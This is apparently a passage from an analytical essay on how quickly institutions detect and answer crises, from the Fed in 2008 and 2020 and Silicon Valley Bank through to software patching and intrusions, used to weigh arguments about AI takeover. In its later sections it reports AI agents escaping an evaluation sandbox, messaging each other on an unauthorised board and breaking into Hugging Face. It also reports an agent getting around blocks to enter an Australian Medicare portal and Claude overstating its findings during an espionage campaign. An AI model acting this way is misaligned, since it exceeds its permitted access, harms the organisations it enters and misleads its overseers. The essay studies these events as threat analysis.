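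On the same day, the Fed acted quickly with familiar tools. Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reproduces a briefing on how the Fed put $20 billion and then another $50 billion into money markets on Monday, and a further $50 billion at about eight on Tuesday morning. The committee also approved unlimited swap lines, which let the Fed lend dollars to foreign central banks that then lend them to their own banks.

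The Fed had therefore noticed the trouble and begun treating the symptoms within hours, but it took much longer to understand how much damage the crisis would do. In *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Fligstein finds surprisingly little recognition in the transcripts that a serious meltdown was under way, even after Lehman's collapse. He argues that the committee could not connect the events into one story. Golub, Kaya and Reay find that policymakers and staff knew about the relevant developments in financial markets but paid them infrequent attention. If both accounts are right, more data would probably not have helped much. The Fed spent most of its response lag on attributing.

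Officials spent time in 2008 deciding whether to rescue failing firms because nobody had settled in advance when the government should do so. Bernanke told the Fed's meeting of 16 September that he was "decidedly confused and very muddled" about this, and complained that the Fed had no criteria, no government money set aside and no clear instructions from Congress. American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* quotes him and Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed, who called letting Lehman fail "a calculated bet" and said it would look much worse if investors ran from money market funds. Many people treated these funds as nearly as safe as bank accounts. That same day a large money market fund announced that its losses on Lehman's debt had pushed its shares below their fixed price of a dollar, and a run on such funds followed.

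The Fed agreed that evening to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, a giant insurer. By the end of the year it had cut interest rates to near zero and begun buying bonds to bring down long-term rates. An opponent who had memorised the Fed's recent behaviour would have predicted little of this. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), 2008 was the first time since the Great Depression that the Fed had extended its emergency lending from banks to the wider financial system. The AI argument depends on people being able to respond in new ways, but in this crisis the newest measures came more than a year after the trouble began.

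Letting Lehman fail was the defenders' least predictable move, and it hurt the financial system they were defending. After the rescue of Bear Stearns, investors had some reason to expect another rescue. Refusing one broke the pattern and helped set off a worldwide panic. TheBlaze's *Jokes, Worries and Great Expectations* (2014) quotes Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed, who defended the refusal on the grounds that the market was "beginning to play the Treasury and us". It may not have been much of a choice, since Rosengren said that the Treasury did not want to put money in.

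Bernanke wanted clear rules written down before the next crisis. Such rules make sense against a panic, because people have less reason to run if they know the authorities will protect them. But a hostile AI could use the same rules to predict what the authorities will do next. Defenders who face both threats have to weigh the benefits of being predictable against the risks.

### March 2020

When COVID-19 hit financial markets, the Fed already had most of its 2008 measures ready. On Sunday 15 March 2020 it cut interest rates to near zero, announced large bond purchases and made its swap lines cheaper. The New York Times covered this under the title *The Fed Deployed Its 2008 Arsenal All in One Weekend* (2020). The UK government did not advise social distancing until the next day.

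On 17 March the Fed revived a 2008 programme that bought companies' short-term debt, and on 19 March it extended swap lines to nine more central banks. The Congressional Research Service counted three revived programmes by 20 March and six programmes, some of them new, by 23 March. The Belfer Center's *How is the U.S. Federal Reserve Responding* describes the Fed as using its whole 2008 playbook within weeks. In the earlier crisis, the Fed took from August 2007 to December 2008 to reach near-zero rates and bond buying.

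*Responses of International Central Banks* attributes much of the difference to experience. It also notes that in 2020 the major central banks all saw their situations as broadly similar, which had not been true at the start of the earlier crisis. The cause of the 2020 crisis, a pandemic, was also obvious. The Fed did not have to infer it from scattered market data, so identifying the problem, the stage that had taken longest in 2008, took almost no time.

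Clarida, Duygan-Bump and Scotti (2021), in *The COVID-19 Crisis and the Federal Reserve's Policy Response*, emphasise how many innovative programmes the Fed designed and launched within weeks. Richard Clarida was the Fed's vice chair at the time, so he was partly judging his own work, but other accounts support him to some extent. *Responses of International Central Banks* calls the Fed's direct lending to businesses, states and cities unprecedented in the United States, and Bordo and Duca find that its interventions were broader than those of the previous recession. In a law signed on 27 March, Congress provided up to $500 billion to back the Fed's programmes, a step that Labonte (2020), in *The Federal Reserve’s Response to COVID-19*, also calls unprecedented.

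An opponent who had studied 2008 would have predicted the Fed's actions on 15 March very well, but its actions from 23 March noticeably less well. Eight days is still very fast for new measures. The 2008 playbook probably helped the Fed introduce them quickly, because it could set up old and new programmes under the same emergency powers and did not have to spend its first week redesigning the old ones. So a playbook makes an institution's first moves easier to predict, but it can also help the institution take unpredictable measures sooner.

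### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served mainly technology and life-science companies. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

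Federal Reserve supervisors had been recording the bank's problems for years. Most of the dates in the table come from the Fed's own review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Examiners see weaknesses in how the bank manages interest rate risk, but make no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six formal findings about the bank's access to cash, but leave a recent satisfactory rating alone |
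| August 2022 | They downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | They issue a formal finding on interest rate risk |
| Mid-February 2023 | A briefing to the Fed's Board names the bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks" |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise capital |
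| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw over $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank, with 31 formal findings still open |
| 12 March 2023 | The federal government protects all deposits |

Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. In the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers withdrew more than thirty times that daily average on 9 March 2023, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Withdrawals over the two days would have totaled about 85% of the bank's deposits.

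Most of the delay here was in deciding what to do. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement about the bank's management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In its summary of the review, the Federal Reserve calls their approach "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering evidence by consensus. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change the bank's ratings but in practice sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. Coordination failed even though all the parties were talking to each other. Staff also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, and in 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement on information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

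Secrecy was also an obstacle. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. After discussing a downgrade, senior Fed officials considered removing him from the board but decided that this might reveal confidential information about the bank, according to the inspector general's findings reported by the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

The warnings look clearer now than they did then, and the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledges in its preface that it had the benefit of hindsight and prepared the review in under seven weeks. The staff who wrote it had not supervised the bank, but they worked for the Fed. Still, the bank had about three times as many open findings as similar banks, and the inspector general also criticised the failure to downgrade it before August 2022.

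The authorities needed only a weekend to respond once Silicon Valley Bank had failed. On Sunday 12 March, Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that the bank's customers could reach all their money the next morning, and that customers of Signature Bank, which had also just failed, would lose nothing. The FDIC is the agency that insures bank deposits, but covering the uninsured ones required a legal exception for risks to the whole banking system. The Treasury Secretary and the boards of the Fed and the FDIC all had to approve it, in consultation with the President, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

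The Fed also created a programme that lent to banks for up to a year against government bonds and similar assets. It valued these at face value rather than their lower market price, so that banks would not have to sell them at a loss (Federal Reserve, 2023). The programme had lent $79 billion by 5 April (White, 2023, *Bank Term Funding Program Provides Liquidity to Depository Institutions*).

Regulators had used the same legal exception in 2008, so an observer could reasonably have guessed that they would protect depositors again. But the lending programme was new, and officials had designed it for a problem that the run had only just exposed. Officials responded slowly for more than a year and then acted within two days. Their speed depended heavily on whether they thought they were in an emergency, which again favours a hostile AI that does nothing alarming. Supervisors might record its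 activity at a bank as one more open finding and do very little for months.

### Do institutions learn only the last crisis?

People often accuse institutions of preparing only for the crisis they have just been through. Mark Roe warned in Project Syndicate's *The Regulatory Confidence Cycle*, about six years after the financial crisis, that regulators were concentrating on the failure of another firm the size of Lehman, "like generals fighting the last war", and might relax once they thought they could handle one.

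Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports his view. The bank was much smaller than Lehman, and its trouble came from safe bonds rather than risky mortgages. But the case also suggests that regulators can forget the last crisis, as well as prepare for it too narrowly. In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the Fed loosened rules adopted after the 2008 crisis for banks of this size. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. Its first stress test by supervisors was not due until 2024. In a letter published with the Federal Reserve (2023) review, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that a decade of stability may have led supervisors "to be too accepting".

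Institutions may also fail to learn from a crisis in the first place. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, which alarmed the New York Fed enough that it arranged a rescue by the fund's creditors. A column on VoxEU found that only 12 of 14,253 public Fed documents mentioned the case over the next ten years. This is a crude measure, since officials can apply a lesson without naming its source, but it suggests that the Fed was not preoccupied with its last crisis.

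It seems that what defenders learn in one crisis can help in a very different one if the harm works in a similar way. The best evidence is March 2020. A pandemic has little in common with a mortgage crisis, but both left companies and banks short of dollars, and the same tools helped. The lessons of SARS had helped less against COVID-19, which spread differently. An AI could not assume that old countermeasures would fail just because no one had seen an AI do the same thing before.

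Britain eventually made a more radical change after 1992, giving up a fixed exchange rate instead of trying to defend one faster. HM Treasury's *The Exchange Rate* (2005), a letter written after the exit and later released, calls the devaluation "a blessing in disguise" but still considers how and when to rejoin the ERM. Britain never rejoined, and the pound has floated ever since. Speculators can still bet against it, but they can't force the Bank to defend a fixed rate. This has worked for over thirty years against opponents who do plan.

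The Fed has been much better at keeping its emergency tools between crises than at learning to act on warnings. Its reviewers concede that many of the problems they found at Silicon Valley Bank resemble those in earlier reviews of the Fed's supervision. Three of these four episodes concern the Fed, so the pattern may not be general.

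## Known software flaws and long-undetected intrusions

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve spent months deciding how serious Silicon Valley Bank's problems were. People who defend computer networks often don't have to make that kind of diagnosis. Once a software company has published a fix for a flaw, someone else has already found the problem and its cause. If the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, defenders also know that it is urgent. The owners of the machines only have to install the fix, so patching records show how long an attacker can keep using a tactic after everyone has had the chance to learn of it.

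Organisations often take months to fix known software flaws. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* adds that these figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

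The 26% figure makes defenders look a little worse than they are. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, organisations had partly fixed another 58% of the flaws and left only 16% untouched. A company that has updated 990 of its 1,000 machines has only partly fixed a flaw. It is much safer than before from an attacker who needs one particular machine, but perhaps not from one who could use any of the remaining ten.

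### What the median leaves out

If organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, the typical flaw has no fixing time yet. The 43-day figure therefore seems to describe mainly the flaws that organisations finished fixing. A company that patches half its machines within a week and never patches the rest can keep reporting a short median fixing time.

A survival curve avoids this problem. It starts with every vulnerable machine on the day CISA lists a flaw and records the share still vulnerable each week, including machines that nobody ever patches. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives such a curve, based on more than a billion records that the company analysed for Verizon. It counts each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon's 43 days refers to how long an organisation takes to finish patching, so the two aren't directly comparable. The table's last column is a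 calculation of what would have happened in 2024–25 if defenders had kept up the pace of their first four weeks.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 | 2024–25 at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 77% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 35% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 3.3% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 0.0001% |

The number of open machines halved about every 18 days over the first four weeks. Between day 280 and day 364, the share still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, and at that pace the next halving would take more than two years. Someone who has left a machine open for nine months will probably leave it open for much longer. The steady rate r in the earlier model of decaying tactics therefore fits poorly here.

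Qualys sells software for finding and fixing flaws, and it concludes that companies need more automation. But the curve may well make defenders look better than they are. Flaws that CISA listed late in the period had less time to be counted as old and unfixed, and organisations that pay for scanning are probably more careful than those that don't.

Defenders also often begin responding to a flaw only after attackers have started using it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the past year's investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws on average seven days before a patch existed. Qualys tracked 52 prominent flaws and found that attackers were using half of them before they were publicly disclosed.

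Defenders kept up their pace in 2025 on the flaws they did fix. The median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, even though the number of vulnerable instances rose by 78% in a year. Tod Beardsley, formerly head of a vulnerability response section at CISA and now at the security company runZero, points to Verizon's suggestion that this pace may be a "speed of light" for patching. At their best, organisations fix 30–40% of instances in the first week. AI tools that write and install fixes might raise that limit.

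Some of the delay comes from poor coordination within a single company. The security team finds the flaw, another team runs the machine, and a third decides when it may be switched off. Qualys lists unclear ownership and restricted maintenance hours among the reasons old flaws stay open. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also found that the unfixed rate varied by type of software and was highest in tools for software developers, although nearly every category was above 50%.

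### Any one of them, or all of them

Suppose the number of open systems halved every 43 days. After 180 days, the share still open would be 2^(−180/43), or about 5.5%. If each system is open or closed independently, an attacker who needs any one of 100 systems finds one with probability 1 − 0.945^100, or about 99.6%. An attacker who needs ten particular systems succeeds with probability 0.055^10, or about one in four trillion.

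Changing the assumptions moves these numbers enormously.

| Assumption | Any one of 100 | All of ten particular systems |
|---|---|---|
| 43-day half-life, independent systems | 99.6% | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 13.4% still open, as Qualys found after 182 days | Almost certain | 1 in 540 million |
| 5.5% open, but each system has 16 such flaws and any of them will do | Almost certain | 1 in 180 |
| One company owns all the systems, and 5.5% of companies patch nothing while the rest patch everything | 5.5% | 5.5% |

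The least realistic assumption is that each machine is vulnerable independently of the others. Machines in one company share administrators, budgets and neglect, so they tend to be all vulnerable or all secure. This greatly helps an attacker who needs all ten machines, but it hurts an attacker who needs just one, because a well-run company may have no vulnerable machines.

Verizon's 26% figure implies that more flaws stay unfixed for a long time than the half-life suggests. If 74% of organisations have still not fully fixed a flaw, the chance that ten particular organisations all have it open somewhere is 0.74^10, or about 5%. The flaw may be on a machine that no outsider can reach, so 5% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the chance that an attacker could use that one flaw against all ten. But an attacker can usually try several flaws, and some break-ins don't need one. Verizon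 found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, while others began with things like stolen passwords and deceived employees.

Defenders can also block an attack without patching. When a flaw called Log4Shell turned up in thousands of programs in 2021, many companies could not find all their copies of the flawed code. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that companies that restricted outgoing traffic gained time to look.

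Attackers lose interest in old flaws, too. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security blog post, reports from the full study that the chance of seeing a flaw exploited again roughly halves by 30 days, again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. But if attackers move on because newer flaws are easier to use, the old ones still work for anyone patient enough to try them, which might include an AI agent.

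Slow patching therefore supports the objection to step 2 of the argument against takeover mainly where an AI needs to gain access to a system. An AI that had to seize and hold many particular systems would be much closer to the case in the right-hand column of the table, and it would need all of them to be vulnerable at the same time.

### How long intruders stay

Defenders get a warning when a flaw is published, but not when an intruder is already inside. Kutscher reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities.

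Intrusions come to light much sooner than they did in 2015, when the median intrusion went undetected for 146 days, according to an article that Fixed Intel reposted. Defenders have improved, but some of the change probably comes from the attackers, since ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the attacker told the victim in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, and third parties told them in the remaining 34%. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found.

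Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that gives them continuing access to a network, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their network logs for only 90 days. An organisation with that policy that discovers an intruder after 393 days has already deleted the records of the first ten months. It may be unable to tell how the intruder got in or what else the intruder reached, which also slows attribution and response. An AI that went undetected for that long would have had over a year to watch how the organisation normally behaved.

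Criminals also benefit from speed. Often one group breaks in and hands its access to a second group, which does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Staff can no longer safely leave minor alerts until the afternoon, and Mandiant now advises treating them as urgent.

### How much attackers using AI rely on familiar techniques

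So far, attackers who use AI have mostly used it for things that defenders have seen before. For the malware functions that attackers asked AI to help with, Verizon found a median of 55 known examples that already did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI is mainly automating and scaling "techniques defenders already know how to detect", and Verizon's warning that this might already be obsolete. The incidents in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) end on 31 October 2025, which is a long time ago for a claim about AI. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

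The evidence on attackers' use of AI comes largely from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move around inside a network after breaking in, when an attacker has to adapt to whatever is there. But use was shifting toward that stage, and the share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

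These are attackers whom Anthropic caught and understood well enough to classify. More careful ones may have gone unnoticed or used other companies' models.

All 13,873 actions in the study fit the catalogue, but this is little evidence of whether the attacks were new, because the catalogue lists kinds of moves and an attacker can combine familiar moves in a way that no one has tried. The National Law Review quotes Verizon as saying that the more novel cases chained several stages together or let an AI agent make "executive decisions about the targets".

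The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about thirty organisations around the world as targets, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did most of the work, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the campaign as needing human input at only a few key moments. The campaign was novel because of how much the agent did on its own. It used 30 catalogued techniques, against a median of 16 for all the accounts studied, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

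Guru and colleagues also report that the agent adapted its approach when it encountered systems that nobody had anticipated. This counts against a strict version of step 3, in which an agent fails as soon as its surroundings stop resembling its training. But nobody had put those systems there to stop the intrusion or was changing them in response, so the campaign tested how the agent handled unfamiliar systems, with very little adaptive opposition. In its original account, Anthropic also said that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

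Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and, over the next ten days, banned the accounts and alerted affected organisations. It could do this because the attackers were sending their instructions through Anthropic's service. An AI running on computers that its developer did not control would not have had this weakness.

### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

The next two cases involve human spies, so we can learn about the defenders from them but very little about what an AI can do. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders were inside SolarWinds by September 2019. From late March 2020, about 18,000 customers installed official Orion updates that contained the intruders' hidden code. US officials later counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders went on to exploit.

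One supplier had in effect turned many targets into one. An attacker who needs to break into ten particular organisations has almost no chance if he must find an unpatched flaw in each, but a much better chance if all ten trust the same update.

The security company FireEye noticed the campaign in late 2020, after the intruders had broken into FireEye itself. Staff had asked an employee about a second phone that somebody had registered to the employee's account. FireEye traced the break-in to Orion, told SolarWinds on 12 December and announced the finding publicly the next day. By then, about fifteen months had passed since the intruders entered SolarWinds, and more than eight since the first infected update.

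Several organizations had each found evidence of the SolarWinds intrusion earlier, but for more than six months nobody put it together. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had spotted odd traffic from a server running Orion in late May 2020. Investigators asked SolarWinds about it, and the company's engineers found no flaw in their code. The department says it told CISA at the time, but the National Security Agency did not hear about it. That summer, the security company Volexity also traced an intrusion at a think tank to an Orion server, but it did not discover how the intruders had got into the program.

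The response was very fast once FireEye had published. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products that same night and to report by noon the next day that they had done so. Within days, Microsoft and other companies had taken over the internet address from which the hidden code got its instructions. These steps did not depend on knowing who was responsible, and the US government did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, later found that agencies had shared information slowly and that some had kept too few records to show what the intruders had done.

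The intruders had to change their methods once they could no longer use Orion, but they already had others. In October 2021 Microsoft reported that the same group was targeting companies that resell and manage cloud services, using well-known techniques such as guessing common passwords and sending deceptive emails. In January 2024 Microsoft discovered the group in its own corporate email. The group had got in by guessing the password of an old test account.

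Once the defenders knew about the elaborate tactic, they defeated it within days, and the group fell back on standard tactics taught in security courses. This is some evidence that attackers benefit from having a broad range of tactics.

### Salt Typhoon, public from 2024

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of intruders whom the US government links to China. They broke into telephone and internet companies, and at some American carriers they reached call records and the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The public learned of this from press reports in September and October 2024. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint warning that dated the activity to at least 2021, so the intruders had been active for around three years before the public heard of them.

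Government staff had seen the group before that without recognizing it. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, said in January 2025 that her agency had first found the group on federal networks and treated it as a separate campaign with a different name. That discovery later helped investigators connect the group to the carrier intrusions. As with Orion, people noticed the activity fairly early but took much longer to attribute it.

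Acting on the discovery took longer still. In December 2024 the White House said that the group had compromised at least eight American carriers, and later that month it added a ninth. A CISA official said that it was impossible to predict when the carriers would get the intruders out completely. AT&T and Verizon announced at the end of that month that their networks were clear or that they had contained the problem. (This is the same Verizon that publishes the breach study.)

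The bodies involved held different parts of the solution. The FBI and the intelligence agencies knew most about the group, the carriers ran the equipment, and the Federal Communications Commission could write rules for the carriers. In January 2025 the commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions. In November 2025, under a new chairman, it withdrew the ruling, which it called unlawful and ineffective, and cited voluntary improvements by the carriers. A federal board that investigates major cyber incidents was examining the case when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

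A hostile AI would have found these reversals hard to forecast, but they did nothing to hinder the intruders. Northern Ireland's on-and-off restrictions in the autumn of 2020 were similar.

Publicity did not force the intruders to find new methods. In December 2024 and January 2025, after the story had been in the news for months, the security company Recorded Future observed the group trying to break into more than 1,000 Cisco network devices worldwide through two flaws that Cisco had disclosed and patched in October 2023. In their joint warning of August 2025, the agencies reported that the group had had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that they had not seen it use any flaw that was still secret. This is about as close as a real case comes to the objection to step 2, because skilled human opponents got into national telephone networks with methods that anyone could look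 up, and kept using them after governments had named the group.

The difference from SolarWinds seems to be how many people had to act. Unplugging Orion was inconvenient, but each agency could do it in an afternoon, and seizing a single address disrupted the hidden code everywhere. The carriers' weaknesses were spread across a lot of old equipment with many owners, and nobody can switch off the telephone network to clean it.

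T-Mobile had an easier job and did it well. In November 2024 it said it had recently detected attempts to enter its systems from another provider's network, possibly by Salt Typhoon. It cut its connection to that provider, and by its own account the intruders got no sensitive customer data. The attempt failed because one company detected it early and had the authority to end the connection.

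## Two break-ins by AI agents in 2026

T-Mobile stopped its intruders because the same company saw the attack and controlled the connection. OpenAI was best placed to stop the AI agents that broke into two organisations in mid-2026, because it was running them, but it did not know what they were doing. In July a large group of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Three weeks earlier, another agent had got into an Australian government website. OpenAI discovered that break-in only in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to search through old activity.

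### Hugging Face, July 2026

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. While OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities, the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

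Hugging Face therefore noticed within five days of the start. OpenAI took nine days to realise that the attackers were its own agents, although it had their records. As with SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon, people saw that something was wrong before they knew who was behind it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to take control of anything.

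The dates leave room for very little adaptive opposition. Hugging Face's announcement could warn other defenders, but it came three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI's containment came a week after. Any opposition the agents met while they were acting must have come from Hugging Face's own systems and staff. That opposition may be what matters most, since security staff often start blocking an intruder before they tell the public. But Hugging Face could not switch the agents off, and the people who could did not yet know that they needed to.

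The agents also benefited from their numbers. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but if the agents' chances are independent, at least one of 700 will succeed about 97% of the time. The real advantage is smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But agents that share a message board can all copy whatever works for one of them. Defenders also share fixes, but they usually have to wait for somebody to approve the downtime.

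It is harder to say how unfamiliar the situation was to the agents. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, but doing so may not have been far outside their training, because a model that can do well in a hacking evaluation has probably practised a lot of hacking. Someone who thinks agents fail in novel situations could accept everything METR found and reply that breaking into a website is not very novel for such an agent.

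### The Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency that runs it, Services Australia, also ran a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers could look up totals. The site was separate from the systems that hold patients' claims and personal details.

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

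Much of what happened next is known from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, and failed. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal and got in. (It was still 18 June in the United States, which is probably why many accounts give that date.)

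The harm was small. The agent read internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed any patient's records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor". Still, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the break-in could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

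News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

| What had to happen | Done by | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the break-in | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 4 |
| The Prime Minister's office and other national bodies hear of it | About 19 September | 4 |

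OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier. If so, the 54 days would be slightly shorter and the 29 days slightly longer.

Services Australia never noticed the break-in on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed with a suggestion that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, Information Age reports. Kwon had some reason to say both things, since they make OpenAI's model sound less alarming and its late email more valuable. But the government has not contradicted him, and it had 83 days to find the breach before the email arrived.

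### What stood in the agent's way

The portal did refuse some of the agent's requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said that blocks had clearly told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. Somebody had set up these blocks in advance, and nobody changed them in response to the agent because nobody knew it was there. By the definition used so far, the agent met no adaptive opposition.

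Faster institutions would have made almost no difference to the operation itself. Suppose Services Australia had changed something that mattered to the agent once a day on average, at random times. That would be extraordinarily often for a government website, but the chance of a change in any given hour would be only about 4%. Against an agent that takes only an hour, defenders need either automatic systems that react to suspicious behaviour or someone watching at the time with permission to act.

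Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, so people were probably on duty that morning. A single agent sending requests to a public website for an hour is much harder to spot than 700 agents over three days, which may partly explain why Hugging Face noticed its intruders and Services Australia did not.

The government had also had some warning about the agency's defences. An earlier audit by the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, found that Services Australia had only partly implemented effective ways to investigate and respond to cyber incidents. The agency agreed to ten recommendations. Like the open findings at Silicon Valley Bank, the audit shows that people can correctly identify a weakness long before anyone exploits it.

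The failure to notice an intruder in a statistics website is weak evidence about how well people would guard a power grid. The portal was an old system that held nothing very sensitive, and a sensible agency would spend most of its effort watching the systems that hold patients' claims. If an agent had tried the same thing there, someone might have noticed within minutes.

At the Institute of Health and Welfare, fixed defences were enough to keep the agent from the non-public data it was trying to reach. But the agent only needed an answer to its question, so it could go elsewhere when one body refused it. It was in the same position as the attacker who can use any one of 100 systems. If the answer had existed only at the institute, the agent would have had to get past those defences or give up.

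The agent's persistence is only weak evidence about whether a learned repertoire fails in new situations. The agent ran into an obstacle, tried another source, and got past the obstacles that followed. This looks like the ordinary problem-solving that developers train agents to do. As in the 2025 espionage campaign, the systems were unfamiliar, but nobody was changing them to stop the agent.

### An email to a public mailbox

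OpenAI's search for old incidents covered billions of training and evaluation runs, with AI models helping to read them. After finding the Australian incident, OpenAI spent about another month on what it called "validating and investigating the facts". During that time, Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports, relaying the Guardian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person on 1 September, and nobody raised the breach. Altman may not have known about it, in which case the information had failed to reach him as well as the Australian government.

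The email finally arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, in a mailbox where the public can report security problems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, says staff checked this mailbox once a day. They opened the email on Friday afternoon, about 35 hours after it arrived. On Monday they started checking whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

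The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard even later, nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, even though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

People who find flaws in government websites are supposed to write to a mailbox like this one, and checking it once a day and then testing each claim is a reasonable way to handle their reports. But OpenAI was also reporting an intrusion. Its email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one.

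Kwon blamed the delay partly on how new the situation was. He told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), likewise calls the episode a new kind of cyber incident. The novelty seems to have caused more trouble for the defenders than for the agent, since neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had a procedure for telling a foreign government that an AI model had accidentally broken into its website.

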